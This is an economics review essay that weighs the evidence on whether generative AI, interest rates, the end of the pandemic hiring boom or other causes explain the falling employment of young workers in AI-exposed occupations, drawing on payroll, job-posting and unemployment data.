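The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that this tightening, the sharpest in four decades, is the most plausible reason for the trouble young workers are having. But controlling for interest rates barely changes the coefficient, from −0.179 to −0.178. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, also tend to have little exposure to AI, so they don't fit the pattern well.

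This test depends on how accurately sensitivity to interest rates is measured. The measure is based on the effects of rate changes before 2020, which worked mostly through industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies that had relied on cheap capital. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilized and then fallen, which is further evidence against interest rates as the explanation.

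Technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and later cutbacks do not account for the result either. In the sample of firms observed since 2021, the coefficient is −0.193 overall, −0.190 without computer occupations, and −0.166 without technology firms.

A stricter test compares occupations within the same firm in the same month, which removes any shock that affects the whole firm equally. In this test, young workers' employment falls by about 7 percent in the most exposed quintile and 11 percent in the next one, relative to the least exposed. These declines are smaller than those in the regression across occupations, probably in part because of differences between firms. If exposure is the cause, the larger decline in the second most exposed quintile is odd. When the sample includes only firms with many young workers, the estimate for the most exposed quintile is no longer statistically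 significant, and it has weakened since the paper's first version.

### Remote work

Remote work might also hurt beginners, because they learn less when their colleagues are at home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler found that AI exposure no longer predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires once they controlled for remote work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same specification to ADP's data, with both variables included, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work disappeared.

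The equations were the same, so the disagreement must come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and seniority labels for each role, while the ADP version used age. Neither team's result is clearly better. In the ADP estimates, occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI had a junior share of hires 1.5 percentage points lower in 2025, relative to 2019. But the same comparison gives a 0.6-point difference for 2018, before generative AI, so a sizable part of the 2025 figure is within the range of earlier fluctuations.

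### Education as a confounder or a channel

Controlling for the share of workers with a degree halves the estimate, from −0.18 to −0.09. With a standard error of 0.053, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.01, so the data are consistent with no effect or with an effect as large as the original estimate.

Whether to control for education depends on why graduates are struggling. If school closures during the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, so employers hired fewer of them, education would be a confounder, a separate cause that happens to be more common in exposed occupations. An economist should then remove its influence, and −0.09 would be the better estimate. But if AI is good at applying what people learn from textbooks, so employers need fewer beginners whose main asset is that knowledge, education is the channel through which AI reduces hiring. Controlling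 for it would remove part of the effect the economist wants to measure, and −0.18 would be the better estimate.

The regression is identical in both cases, so it can't show which is right. Comparing occupations with similar levels of education helps a little. In occupations where at least 70 percent of workers have degrees, young workers' employment has fallen overall, with only small differences by exposure. This fits either a problem affecting graduates in general or an AI effect in occupations that the exposure scores are too crude to rank. Where at most 30 percent have degrees, young workers' employment has fallen in the most exposed occupations and risen in the least exposed. Worse schooling for graduates doesn't explain this well.

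The comparison is weak, however, because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has a college share above 35 percent, so there is no group of graduate jobs with little exposure to AI to compare with the exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat −0.18 and −0.09 as the ends of a range. That is reasonable if education is the only confounder, but another one could put the true effect outside the range.

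### The pandemic boom

Employment in exposed occupations was already diverging from employment in other occupations before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, the employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile rose relative to those in the least exposed, because office work could continue at home. By mid-2020, their relative employment was about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points, which leaves it about 17 points below that level.

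The pandemic boom had already reversed by November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple return to normal should have stopped at that point, but the decline continued for more than three years. This is their strongest reply to the idea that the aftermath of the pandemic explains the whole gap.

In the same figures, the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release, which is a problem for the AI explanation. Relative employment fell by 13 points in the roughly 29 months from mid-2020 to November 2022, or about 0.45 points a month, and by 17 points over the next 43 months, or about 0.40 a month. AI may have taken over just as an earlier cause faded, but a lasting change that began in 2020, such as remote work or disrupted schooling, could explain the steady pace without a second cause. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary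 of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote that they could not yet say definitively whether AI was responsible.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) measures how young workers in exposed jobs have fared relative to other young workers, then subtracts the same difference for older workers. Government employment records show a relative decline of about 16 percent by this measure. Meng and Chen found similar declines when they applied the same exposure classification to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed. Young people in office jobs evidently fare worse when firms stop hiring, whatever the reason. The current decline has come without a recession, although hiring has been weak.

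### Checks against national data

The American Community Survey (ACS), an annual Census Bureau survey, records age and occupation for a sample of the whole population. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed, with a 95 percent interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. In ADP's data, the gap over the same period was 13.2 points. Limiting the ACS to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, leaves its gap almost unchanged at 1.9 points. The table breaks down the comparison for full-time employees by sector.

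| Sector | Gap in the ACS (percentage points) | Gap in ADP data (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Goods production | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | −1.5 | −8.0 |

The two sources agree closely in the white-collar sectors where people use AI most. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers doing much better in exposed jobs than in others.

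ADP's heavier coverage of white-collar firms explains only a little of the overall difference. Weighting its sector gaps by the survey's employment shares still gives a gap of roughly 11 points. Part of the difference comes from the survey, because the Census Bureau revised its population estimates for 2024, which lowered the weight given to many young workers in less exposed jobs and made the gap look smaller. Counting respondents without weights roughly doubles the survey's overall gap, to between 4 and 5 points, but that is still about a third of ADP's.

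The remainder may reflect the kind of firms in the sample. If young people who would once have joined large established companies now find similar work at small or new ones, ADP's data would show a decline that did not occur nationally. The evidence for a real decline in white-collar sectors is therefore fairly good, but 19 percent is not a reliable estimate of the decline across the whole economy.

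*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) avoids relying on a selected group of firms by using Census Bureau records that link workers to employers. These records give industries but not occupations, so a receptionist at a software company counts as exposed and a programmer at a hospital may not. In the most exposed fifth of industry-state combinations, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from fewer hires, and the association between exposure and falling employment appeared in most sectors of the economy.

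By early 2025 the hiring rate in these industries had largely recovered, but only because employment had shrunk. If an industry with 1,000 young workers cuts its annual hires from 300 to 264, its hiring rate falls from 30 percent to 26.4 percent. Once employment has fallen to 880, the same 264 hires are again 30 percent of the workforce. An analyst who looked only at the rate would wrongly conclude that hiring had recovered, although the industry was still hiring 36 fewer young workers a year.

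Tucker also tested the interest-rate explanation another way, by estimating how each industry had responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Exposed industries were not especially sensitive to these changes on average. Still, monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment through mid-2025, though not for the sudden drop in hiring. This is a larger role than the ADP regression suggests. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Tucker found some evidence that trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

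### Comparing firms that adopted AI with those that did not

All these studies infer AI's effect from what AI could do in an occupation. A more direct test is whether junior jobs disappeared at the firms that adopted AI.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used online résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its work, and 10,433 firms had by March 2025. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their own use of chatbots and their employers' policies, then linked the answers to official records of jobs, hours and earnings.

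| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Denmark |
| Sign of adoption | An advertisement for an AI integrator | Employer encourages chatbot use |
| Last data | March 2025 | December 2024 |
| Junior employment at adopters, relative to other firms | About 9 percent lower after six quarters | No measurable difference |
| Total hours and earnings | Not the main outcome | Effects above 2 percent ruled out |

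At the US adopters, junior employment began to fall in early 2023, mainly because these firms hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept rising on its previous trend. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors and seniors within the same firm, which removes shocks that affect both equally, and again found a decline of about 9 percent. They found no sign that juniors at adopting firms were more sensitive to monetary policy.

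Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study raises the most serious doubt about the link with AI. It found that early-career employment had fallen in exposed occupations there too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This held even where employers also provided their own chatbots and training. An economist with only the occupational data might have attributed the decline to AI.

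Both studies may be right, because they measure different things. A firm that hires someone to rebuild its work around AI has made a larger commitment than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot. But Humlum and Vestergaard question whether job advertisements capture actual use of a general-purpose tool. The US firms that adopted AI were also much larger than other firms and may have had other reasons to change their hiring. The Danish study compares workplaces with more and less chatbot use, since about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did not promote them.

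Neither design can measure AI's total effect on employment. Each compares two groups:

change at adopters = change common to all firms + effect of adopting

change at non-adopters = change common to all firms

Comparing the trend in young workers' employment at firms that use AI with the trend at firms that do not isolates the effect of adoption. This removes the effect of a general slump, but also any effect of AI that reaches every firm. If an advertising agency that uses AI takes clients from one that does not, the second agency may be the one that cuts staff. Adopters would then appear to protect jobs even if total employment had fallen. If the second agency instead hires the juniors whom the first turns away, the comparison exaggerates the total loss.

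The US estimate is also too small to explain the national pattern by itself. Adopters accounted for about 16 percent of employment in the résumé data. If they had the same share of junior jobs, a 9 percent decline among adopters would amount to only about 1.4 percent of all junior jobs, compared with the 12 percent that Tucker found in the most exposed industries. Unless there is another cause, firms that use AI without advertising for an integrator would have to account for much of the rest.

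Hosseini and Lichtinger find it surprising that the decline started so early, since automation usually takes longer to affect employment. They suggest that some employers stopped hiring for jobs that AI could not yet do but that they expected it to take over soon. Such a decline would be difficult to classify as either cyclical or structural, because the jobs will not return if the employers are right, but hiring could recover without any improvement in overall demand if they overestimated AI.

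## Job postings and the timing of the hiring slowdown

Job postings suggest that the hiring slowdown began before ChatGPT's release. Employers usually advertise before they hire, so postings can show a change in demand months before payroll records do.

### The case for interest rates

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) base their interest-rate explanation on more than 238 million US job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, collected by the data company Lightcast. They use the same exposure scores as Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates, and then fell sharply. Both economists work at Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in the answer, but other researchers have found a similarly early start to the slowdown.

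They also doubt that AI could have affected employment so quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software engineers and customer service workers as examples, and almost half of the decline in young workers' employment in those two occupations had happened by June 2023. But other companies had only been able to build ChatGPT into their own software since March, and OpenAI did not offer a business version until August. In late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in the next six months.

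This objection does not apply if employers stopped hiring in expectation of AI, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* cites an experiment in which employers saw evidence of what AI could do. They raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans. The decline also began seven months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot explain it.

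Iscenko and Curto Millet link the decline to interest rates because 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Postings for exposed occupations also dropped more sharply in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason. This is good evidence that a hiring gap can open without AI, although a pandemic affects employers differently from a rate increase.

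In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. They relied on a 2020 paper by Gregor Zens and colleagues, which Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited for its finding that rate changes hit workers with easily automated tasks hardest. Both claims could be right, because the tasks that were easiest to automate before 2020 are often not the ones most exposed to language models. The estimates cover workers of all ages, so they do not show how demand for a 23-year-old programmer responds to higher rates.

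### How a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

Iscenko and Curto Millet's other argument is about aging. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and employers normally hire 100 people aged 22 each year to replace those who retire. For one year they hire nobody and lay nobody off. The 22–25 group shrinks from 400 to 300, or by 25 percent, because its 100 oldest members move into the 26–30 group and no new hires replace them. Every older group stays the same size, because 100 people age into it while 100 others age out or retire.

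Total employment has fallen by only 2.3 percent. Employers have simply stopped hiring, but an economist who looked at employment by age might conclude that they had begun to disfavor young workers.

A smaller but permanent cut in hiring takes effect more slowly. The table shows this for a 20 percent cut in the same occupation.

| Years since the cut | Change in employment, ages 22–25 (percent) | Change in employment, ages 26–30 (percent) |
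|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | −20 | 0 |
| 5 | −20 | −4 |
| 9 | −20 | −20 |

The gap between young and older workers widens for four years, even though hiring fell only once. In reality, the gap would stop widening sooner because young people often quit and employers have to replace them.

The argument explains why a hiring slowdown hurts the young most, but not what caused the slowdown. The effect on the 22–25 group would be the same if AI had led employers to stop hiring people of all ages. Aging can explain why young workers in exposed occupations did worse than other young workers only if those occupations had a larger fall in hiring or depend more on recruits in their early twenties. Iscenko and Curto Millet say hiring slowed most in exposed occupations. They also found that junior and senior postings there fell roughly in parallel after the spring of 2022, and that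 junior postings stabilized sooner.

### When the gap in postings opened

In the New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa examined the timing with an event study, which estimates the gap between two groups separately for each period. In simplified form, their equation is

ln *vᵢₜ* = *aᵢ* + *cₜ* + *bₜHᵢ* + error

Here *vᵢₜ* is the number of postings for occupation *i* in quarter *t*, *aᵢ* accounts for some occupations always advertising more than others, and *cₜ* accounts for changes in hiring across the whole economy. *Hᵢ* equals 1 if the occupation scores at least 0.2 on Anthropic's exposure measure and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *bₜ* is the difference between the gap in postings between exposed and other occupations in quarter *t* and the same gap in the third quarter of 2022. If AI had caused the decline,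 *bₜ* should have been close to zero before ChatGPT's release and then fallen.

The gap opened before 2022, showed no clear break after the release, and stabilized after 2023. AI became much more capable and more widely used in 2024 and 2025, so a stable gap is hard to reconcile with AI gradually displacing workers. A comparison of junior and senior postings within exposed occupations found no trend. The economists concluded that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not its main driver.

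The result also counts against the interest-rate explanation, because a gap that opened before 2022 predates the first rate increase. Iscenko and Curto Millet dated the peak in exposed postings, whereas the New York Fed economists dated when exposed occupations began to fall behind others, which can happen while postings for exposed occupations are still rising. If restaurants and warehouses were recruiting especially heavily in 2021, for example, the gap would reflect the recovery from the pandemic rather than AI or interest rates.

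The decline also started early outside the United States. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) covers 407 million postings and 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fortune (2026) reported that the junior share of new hires had fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the relative decline began in early 2022. But all four countries' central banks began raising rates between December 2021 and May 2022, so comparing these countries does little to separate the effect of interest rates from other causes.

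### The Swedish timing test

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used this interval to separate the two causes. They analyzed 4.6 million advertisements from Platsbanken, the public employment service's job board, and estimated

ln *vᵢₜ* = *aᵢ* + *cₜ* + *b*₁*RₜHᵢ* + *b*₂*GₜHᵢ* + error

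where *Rₜ* equals 1 from April 2022, *Gₜ* equals 1 from December 2022, and *Hᵢ* marks the most exposed quarter of occupations. The coefficient *b*₁ measures how far postings for exposed occupations fell relative to others after the first rate increase, and *b*₂ measures any further relative fall after ChatGPT.

| Version | *b*₁, after the rate increase (standard error) | *b*₂, after ChatGPT (standard error) |
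|---|---|---|
| Main version, with a Swedish exposure index | −0.127 (0.039) | −0.062 (0.038) |
| With a separate time trend for exposed occupations | −0.068 (0.050) | 0.018 (0.040) |
| With the 2023 score by Eloundou and colleagues | −0.022 (0.043) | −0.096 (0.043) |

In the main version, relative postings fell by about 12 percent after the rate increase, and the further fall after ChatGPT was not statistically significant. With the score used in most US research, the result reverses. The two scores put 85 percent of occupations in the same quartile, so the answer depends heavily on how economists classify the other 15 percent. With the separate time trend, neither coefficient is significant.

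Lodefalk and colleagues also compared each occupation's postings in May to November 2022 with those in January to March, and found that the decline was unrelated to AI exposure. This casts doubt on whether the 12 percent figure reflects an effect of interest rates. That figure is relative to the average since 2020, so part of the fall may have come before the rate increase, as in the New York Fed's data. The evidence is stronger that Swedish postings fell in all four exposure groups after April 2022, which suggests a general slump in hiring.

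Employment of young Swedes changed later. The team used tax records covering all employees to compare exposed and less exposed occupations within the same employer. For workers aged 22 to 25, the employment gap between them stayed close to zero through 2023, then reached 2.9 percent in the first half of 2024 and 5.5 percent a year later. In a later summary, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues reported that most of the decline came from reduced hiring, and that the change in separations was only about a quarter as large. The Riksbank's policy rate peaked in September 2023 and began to fall in May 2024, so the timing fits the spread of AI better than interest rates.

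However, the Swedish occupation data also became less reliable in 2024. The tax records contain no occupations, so the team took them from a separate register that ended in 2023. The share of workers without an occupation code rose from about 10 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025. A graduate who worked in a café in 2023 and became a programmer in 2024 would still count as a café worker. Lodefalk and colleagues argue that such errors would make the measured decline too small. They seem more likely to make it too large, because they leave new recruits out of exposed occupations and count them in less exposed ones. The effect would be greatest among people starting their careers and would begin in 2024, when the gap appeared.

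Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen used a closely related design and found no comparable decline in Finland. Lodefalk and colleagues report that reweighting their sample to match Finland's industries and occupations barely changes the Swedish result, so the difference remains unexplained.

### Unemployment claims and graduates' first jobs

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, by Morgan Frank and colleagues, uses unemployment benefit records to date the downturn in these jobs. Each month from January 2015 to October 2025, US states reported how many claimants had last worked in each of 22 broad occupational groups. The paper compares these counts with employment to estimate unemployment risk, roughly the share of a group's workers who are claiming benefits. Risk in occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI had been displacing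 these workers, their risk should have kept rising.

The team also applied a version of Bai and Perron's test for multiple breaks, which found breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022 at every level of exposure. The April 2022 date is weaker evidence than it looks because the team required at least 12 months between breaks, so after placing one in April 2021, the test could not place the next one before April 2022. Claims were also unusually low in early 2022 after the pandemic, so some increase was likely regardless of AI or interest rates.

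Frank and colleagues tried to separate the effect of interest rates from that of ChatGPT by estimating a regression that let the effect of rates vary with an occupation's exposure. Exposed occupations appeared to do much worse after ChatGPT's release, but this effect disappeared once the regression allowed for that variation. However, the Fed's rate had exceeded 3 percent in only two of the months before the release, so the data contain almost no examples of high rates without ChatGPT, and the researchers acknowledge that the two effects are almost impossible to tell apart. Their regression undermines the claim that ChatGPT was responsible, but it does not establish that interest rates were.

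Unemployment claims also miss most of the people in dispute, because new graduates often do not qualify for benefits. The team used LinkedIn profiles to see which graduating classes were getting exposed jobs. If the class of 2022 took 10 percent of all first jobs at a given point after graduation but only 8 percent of the most exposed ones, its shortfall would be 20 percent. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than earlier classes, and the shortfall began months before ChatGPT's release. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a broader problem for graduates. Profiles are self-reported and leave out many workers, but they are more direct evidence of missing hires than benefit records are.

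The paper suggests a tax change as another possible cause. From 2022, US firms had to spread their tax deductions for domestic research and software development, including developers' salaries, over five years. This raised the short-run cost of employing programmers in the same year that postings for them fell. Nobody has yet reliably estimated how many jobs the change eliminated.

### Does a gap that keeps widening fit the interest-rate explanation?

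The Fed stopped raising rates in July 2023 and began cutting them in September 2024, yet the employment gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this a reason to think AI is playing a part.

The aging example shows why this evidence is not decisive. If relative hiring in exposed occupations fell during 2022 and 2023 and then stayed low, the employment gap could keep widening until 2027 without any further fall in hiring. The New York Fed's results, which show a stable gap in postings, and the ADP data, which show a widening gap in employment, could therefore both be accurate.

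A stronger objection to the interest-rate explanation is that lower rates should have helped exposed occupations recover. The gap in postings that the New York Fed measured stopped growing but had not closed by the end of 2025, more than a year after the first rate cut. This objection is not conclusive either, because hiring may respond slowly and rates remained well above their early-2022 level.

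In their February reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that when they compared occupations within the same firm, the decline among young workers became statistically significant only in 2024. They accepted that other factors probably explained at least part of the earlier decline. A start in 2024 would give firms a more realistic amount of time to adopt AI. However, in August they reported that, after improvements to their data, estimates of this kind depended more on how they specified the analysis, though they still pointed in the same direction.

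Interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom together explain the start of the slowdown better than AI does. They explain its persistence less well, and AI may have contributed from 2024 onward, though research has not yet established how much.

### What a job advertisement counts

Economists who use job postings rely on companies that collect them from many websites. Lightcast searches more than 220,000 online sources a day. The same vacancy may appear on the employer's site and several job boards, so the company has to delete duplicates. If it misses more of them in some occupations, or if its list of sources changes, measured demand will change even when employers' hiring plans have not.

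Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Emma Wiles and John Horton, who found that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. If this has happened most in exposed occupations, where employers are more likely to use AI, stable postings since 2023 could conceal a continuing fall in hires. AI would then be partly responsible for the stable postings, which are the New York Fed's best evidence against displacement.

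AI-written listings can also affect how economists classify jobs. Lightcast infers whether a job is junior or senior from its title and description, so a change in wording can look like a change in demand. Studies using Lightcast data have reached different results. The New York Fed found that junior and senior postings moved together, but Lodefalk and colleagues cite a World Bank study of 285 million Lightcast advertisements in which entry-level postings fell by 18 percent by the third year.

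Job postings also don't record who was hired. Lambert and Schindler found that the junior share of hires fell, which can happen even if junior and senior postings decline in parallel. An employer with many applicants may advertise for a beginner and choose someone with five years' experience. The number of postings would not show this kind of displacement.

One job advertisement can cover several openings. Swedish advertisements state how many people the employer wants, and in Lodefalk and colleagues' data, the least exposed quarter of occupations averaged 2.6 vacancies per advertisement, compared with 1.4 in the most exposed quarter. If a restaurant chain replaced ten advertisements with one for ten waiters, it would appear to have cut its hiring by 90 percent in a count of advertisements. However, counting vacancies instead of advertisements changed the main Swedish estimates only slightly.

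Platsbanken's coverage is harder to check. Swedish law required most employers to advertise with the public employment service until 2007, although the government did not enforce the rule. By 2023, only about 10 percent of job changers and 15 percent of unemployed people who found work did so through the service. White-collar employers are more likely to use other websites. If they have been leaving Platsbanken, its data would show a decline in exposed jobs that did not happen.

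### Using postings to monitor AI's effects

Job postings are well suited to early warning because few other indicators are both as fast and as detailed by occupation. An economist following them could have seen by the summer of 2022 that demand for exposed occupations was falling, several months before the employment decline that Iscenko and Curto Millet date to November. ChatGPT could not have triggered this fall in demand, since it did not exist yet.

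Job postings are much less useful for identifying the cause of a hiring slowdown than for dating it. Higher rates, the end of the pandemic boom, a tax change and AI would all reduce the number of advertisements for programmers. The dates can show that a factor came too late to start the decline, but that factor may still have prolonged it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also does not mark a clean beginning for AI's effects, because the technology was improving before then and has improved much faster since.

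Tracking postings and employment together would be more informative than tracking either alone. If relative postings for exposed occupations have been stable since the end of 2023, and the employment gap for 22- to 25-year-olds has widened since then only because workers hired earlier are aging out of the group, the gap should stop widening by about the end of 2027. If it keeps widening after that, either employers are still cutting their hiring of young people in ways that postings don't show, or more of the young people they hire are leaving.

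## Unemployment flows and the mix of occupations since 2022

Payroll records and job postings come from employers, so they leave out unemployed people. The household survey partly fills this gap by interviewing the same people in consecutive months and recording the last occupation of those who are unemployed. Economists can then compare how quickly former programmers and former cooks find work.

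### Which workers are taking longer to find a job

In *The Ins and Outs of Long-Term Unemployment*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) traced the recent rise in long-term unemployment almost entirely to slower exits from unemployment. They found that layoffs had stayed low, but unemployed people were taking longer to find work. Exits slowed most among people who had been unemployed for 27 weeks or more. The gap between their exit rate and that of the newly unemployed had widened in past recessions, but never before in an expansion.

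The second brief in the series, Borovičková and Macaluso's *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), sorts people by their work history, because two people of the same age and education can have very different careers. Its statistical model classifies about 55 percent of the population as primary workers, who almost always have a job. Another 14 percent are secondary workers, who want to work but are often unemployed. They make up most of the unemployed in nearly every year. The remaining 31 percent are tertiary workers, who spend most of their time outside the labor force.

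| Fall in the job-finding rate (percentage points) | Primary workers | Secondary workers |
|---|---|---|
| Recession of 2007–2009, peak to trough | 19 | 10 |
| November 2022 to September 2025 | 13 | 2 |

Borovičková and Macaluso reason that weak demand makes it harder for everyone to find a job, so they treat movements common to all groups as cyclical and one group's falling behind the others as structural. They then use Webb's patent-based score to split the groups by AI exposure. Exit rates for more and less exposed primary workers usually moved together before 2023. Since then, they have fallen faster for the more exposed workers, while rates for the less exposed have stayed closer to those of secondary workers. The economists conclude that AI is driving the structural part.

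### How much of the slowdown falls on exposed workers

Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, then calculated how much each group had contributed to the national decline. They used five groups: primary workers with high and low exposure, secondary workers with high and low exposure, and all tertiary workers. The national exit rate is the average of the groups' exit rates, weighted by their shares of unemployment. In simplified form, its change is

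change in exit rate = Σ *sᵢ* Δ*oᵢ* + effect of changes in the shares

where *sᵢ* is group *i*'s share of the unemployed and *oᵢ* is the share of that group who leave unemployment in a month.

Between July 2023 and March 2026, secondary workers in less exposed occupations contributed more to the decline than any other group. Together with less exposed primary workers, they accounted for roughly half of it. Workers in highly exposed occupations accounted for at most about a third. Changes in the groups' shares contributed less than 3 percent, so most of the remainder must come from tertiary workers.

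The exit rate from unemployment fell most among exposed primary workers, but few of them are unemployed at any time. It fell less among secondary workers, who make up many more of the unemployed. The rate also counts people who stop looking for work, and those exits have slowed too.

One-third is the exposed workers' share of the slowdown, not the share that AI caused. Suppose exposed workers are 25 percent of the unemployed and their exit rate falls by 12 points, while everyone else's falls by 8. The national rate falls by 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 8 = 9 points, and exposed workers contribute 3 of those, or a third. But if their rate would have fallen by 8 points anyway, exposure explains only 0.25 × 4 = 1 point, or a ninth of the decline.

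AI's share could also be larger than this method implies. A programmer who can't find a programming job may apply for work in a shop, making it harder for former shop assistants to find a job. The exit rates of less exposed workers would then fall because of AI, but the method would count that fall as aggregate.

### From a divergence to a cause

The economists themselves say that primary workers' job-finding rate falls most in every recession, so some divergence is normal when demand weakens. It fell 9 points more than secondary workers' rate in the 2007–2009 recession and 11 points more in the recent period. But in the earlier recession, the rate for primary workers fell about twice as much as the rate for secondary workers. At that ratio, the recent 2-point fall for secondary workers would have come with a 4-point fall for primary workers. The rate for primary workers fell 13 points, so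 the other 9 need another explanation.

AI is one possible explanation, but Webb's exposure score is not a good enough test of it. Webb published the score before ChatGPT existed. Borovičková and Macaluso's decomposition splits workers at the median, so the highly exposed group covers a very wide range of jobs. The decomposition also does not control for remote work or pandemic over-hiring, which were both common in high-scoring jobs such as programming, financial analysis and engineering. In the Richmond Fed's *The Rise in Long-Term Unemployment* (2026), an interview about the research, Macaluso called exposure measures "somewhat theoretical" because nobody has observed which tasks workers have stopped doing.

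A similar gap between more and less exposed primary workers opened briefly in the early 2000s. The two economists attribute it to the spread of personal computers, but offices had been buying those since the 1980s. The dot-com collapse of 2000 and 2001 was sudden and hit many of the programmers and engineers whom Webb's score ranks as exposed. If the collapse opened the gap, a slump in one part of the economy can produce the same pattern without a new technology. The current gap has lasted longer, which favors a structural explanation, but interest rates also stayed high for a long time.

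### Unemployment in the most exposed occupations

Ahn and Carollo, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used the 2023 exposure scores instead of Webb's. They sorted workers by the share of their tasks exposed to AI and compared unemployment at the end of 2022 with unemployment in the first half of 2026.

| Share of tasks exposed (percent) | Share of the labor force (percent) | Rise in unemployment (points) |
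|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 34 | 0.4 |
| 25–50 | 43 | 0.4 |
| 50–75 | 19 | 0.6 |
| 75 and over | 4 | 1.4 |

Unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers, bookkeepers, data entry keyers and writers, rose mainly because people took longer to find work. Separations increased only slightly. In past downturns, unemployment rose more in less exposed occupations, such as cooks and construction laborers. The recent pattern is the reverse, so an ordinary recession explains it poorly. Either AI or a slump confined to technology and finance would explain it better.

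The most exposed group is too small to have much effect on national unemployment. A 1.4-point rise in unemployment among 4 percent of the labor force adds about 0.06 points to the national rate, which rose by 0.7 points between November 2022 and May 2026.

About 0.2 of those 0.7 points came from unemployed people whose exposure Ahn and Carollo could not measure directly. Nearly all of them were entering the labor force for the first time, and most had no previous occupation. When the economists gave them the average score of people with similar characteristics and little work history, the rise in the least exposed group went from 0.4 to 0.9 points, and the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 1.0 to 0.5 points. A graduate who would have become a programmer in 2021 but has never found a job might count as a low-exposure worker. The method is therefore least reliable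 for the missing hires that other research has emphasized.

More direct evidence on new graduates is reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June, July and August 2026, when many graduates start looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers. Nor had it risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree, even counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations where remote work was available. Borovičková and Macaluso found only a modest fall in the job-finding rate of new entrants. However, a graduate who settles for a café job counts as employed in both studies, so neither rules out a loss of entry-level office jobs.

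### Estimating the effect on the natural rate

Ahn and Carollo estimate that the natural rate of unemployment has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since the end of 2022, which equals about 340,000 people in today's labor force. Their two methods gave similar figures.

One starts from a definition that Richard Jackman and Stephen Roper proposed in 1987. They defined structural unemployment as the number of jobseekers in the wrong sector, the same idea of mismatch that Lazear and Spletzer later used. Ahn and Carollo used the matching function to express this in terms of how unequal people's chances of finding a job are:

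rise in structural unemployment ≈ *u* / (*a* *f* √(2π)) × rise in dispersion

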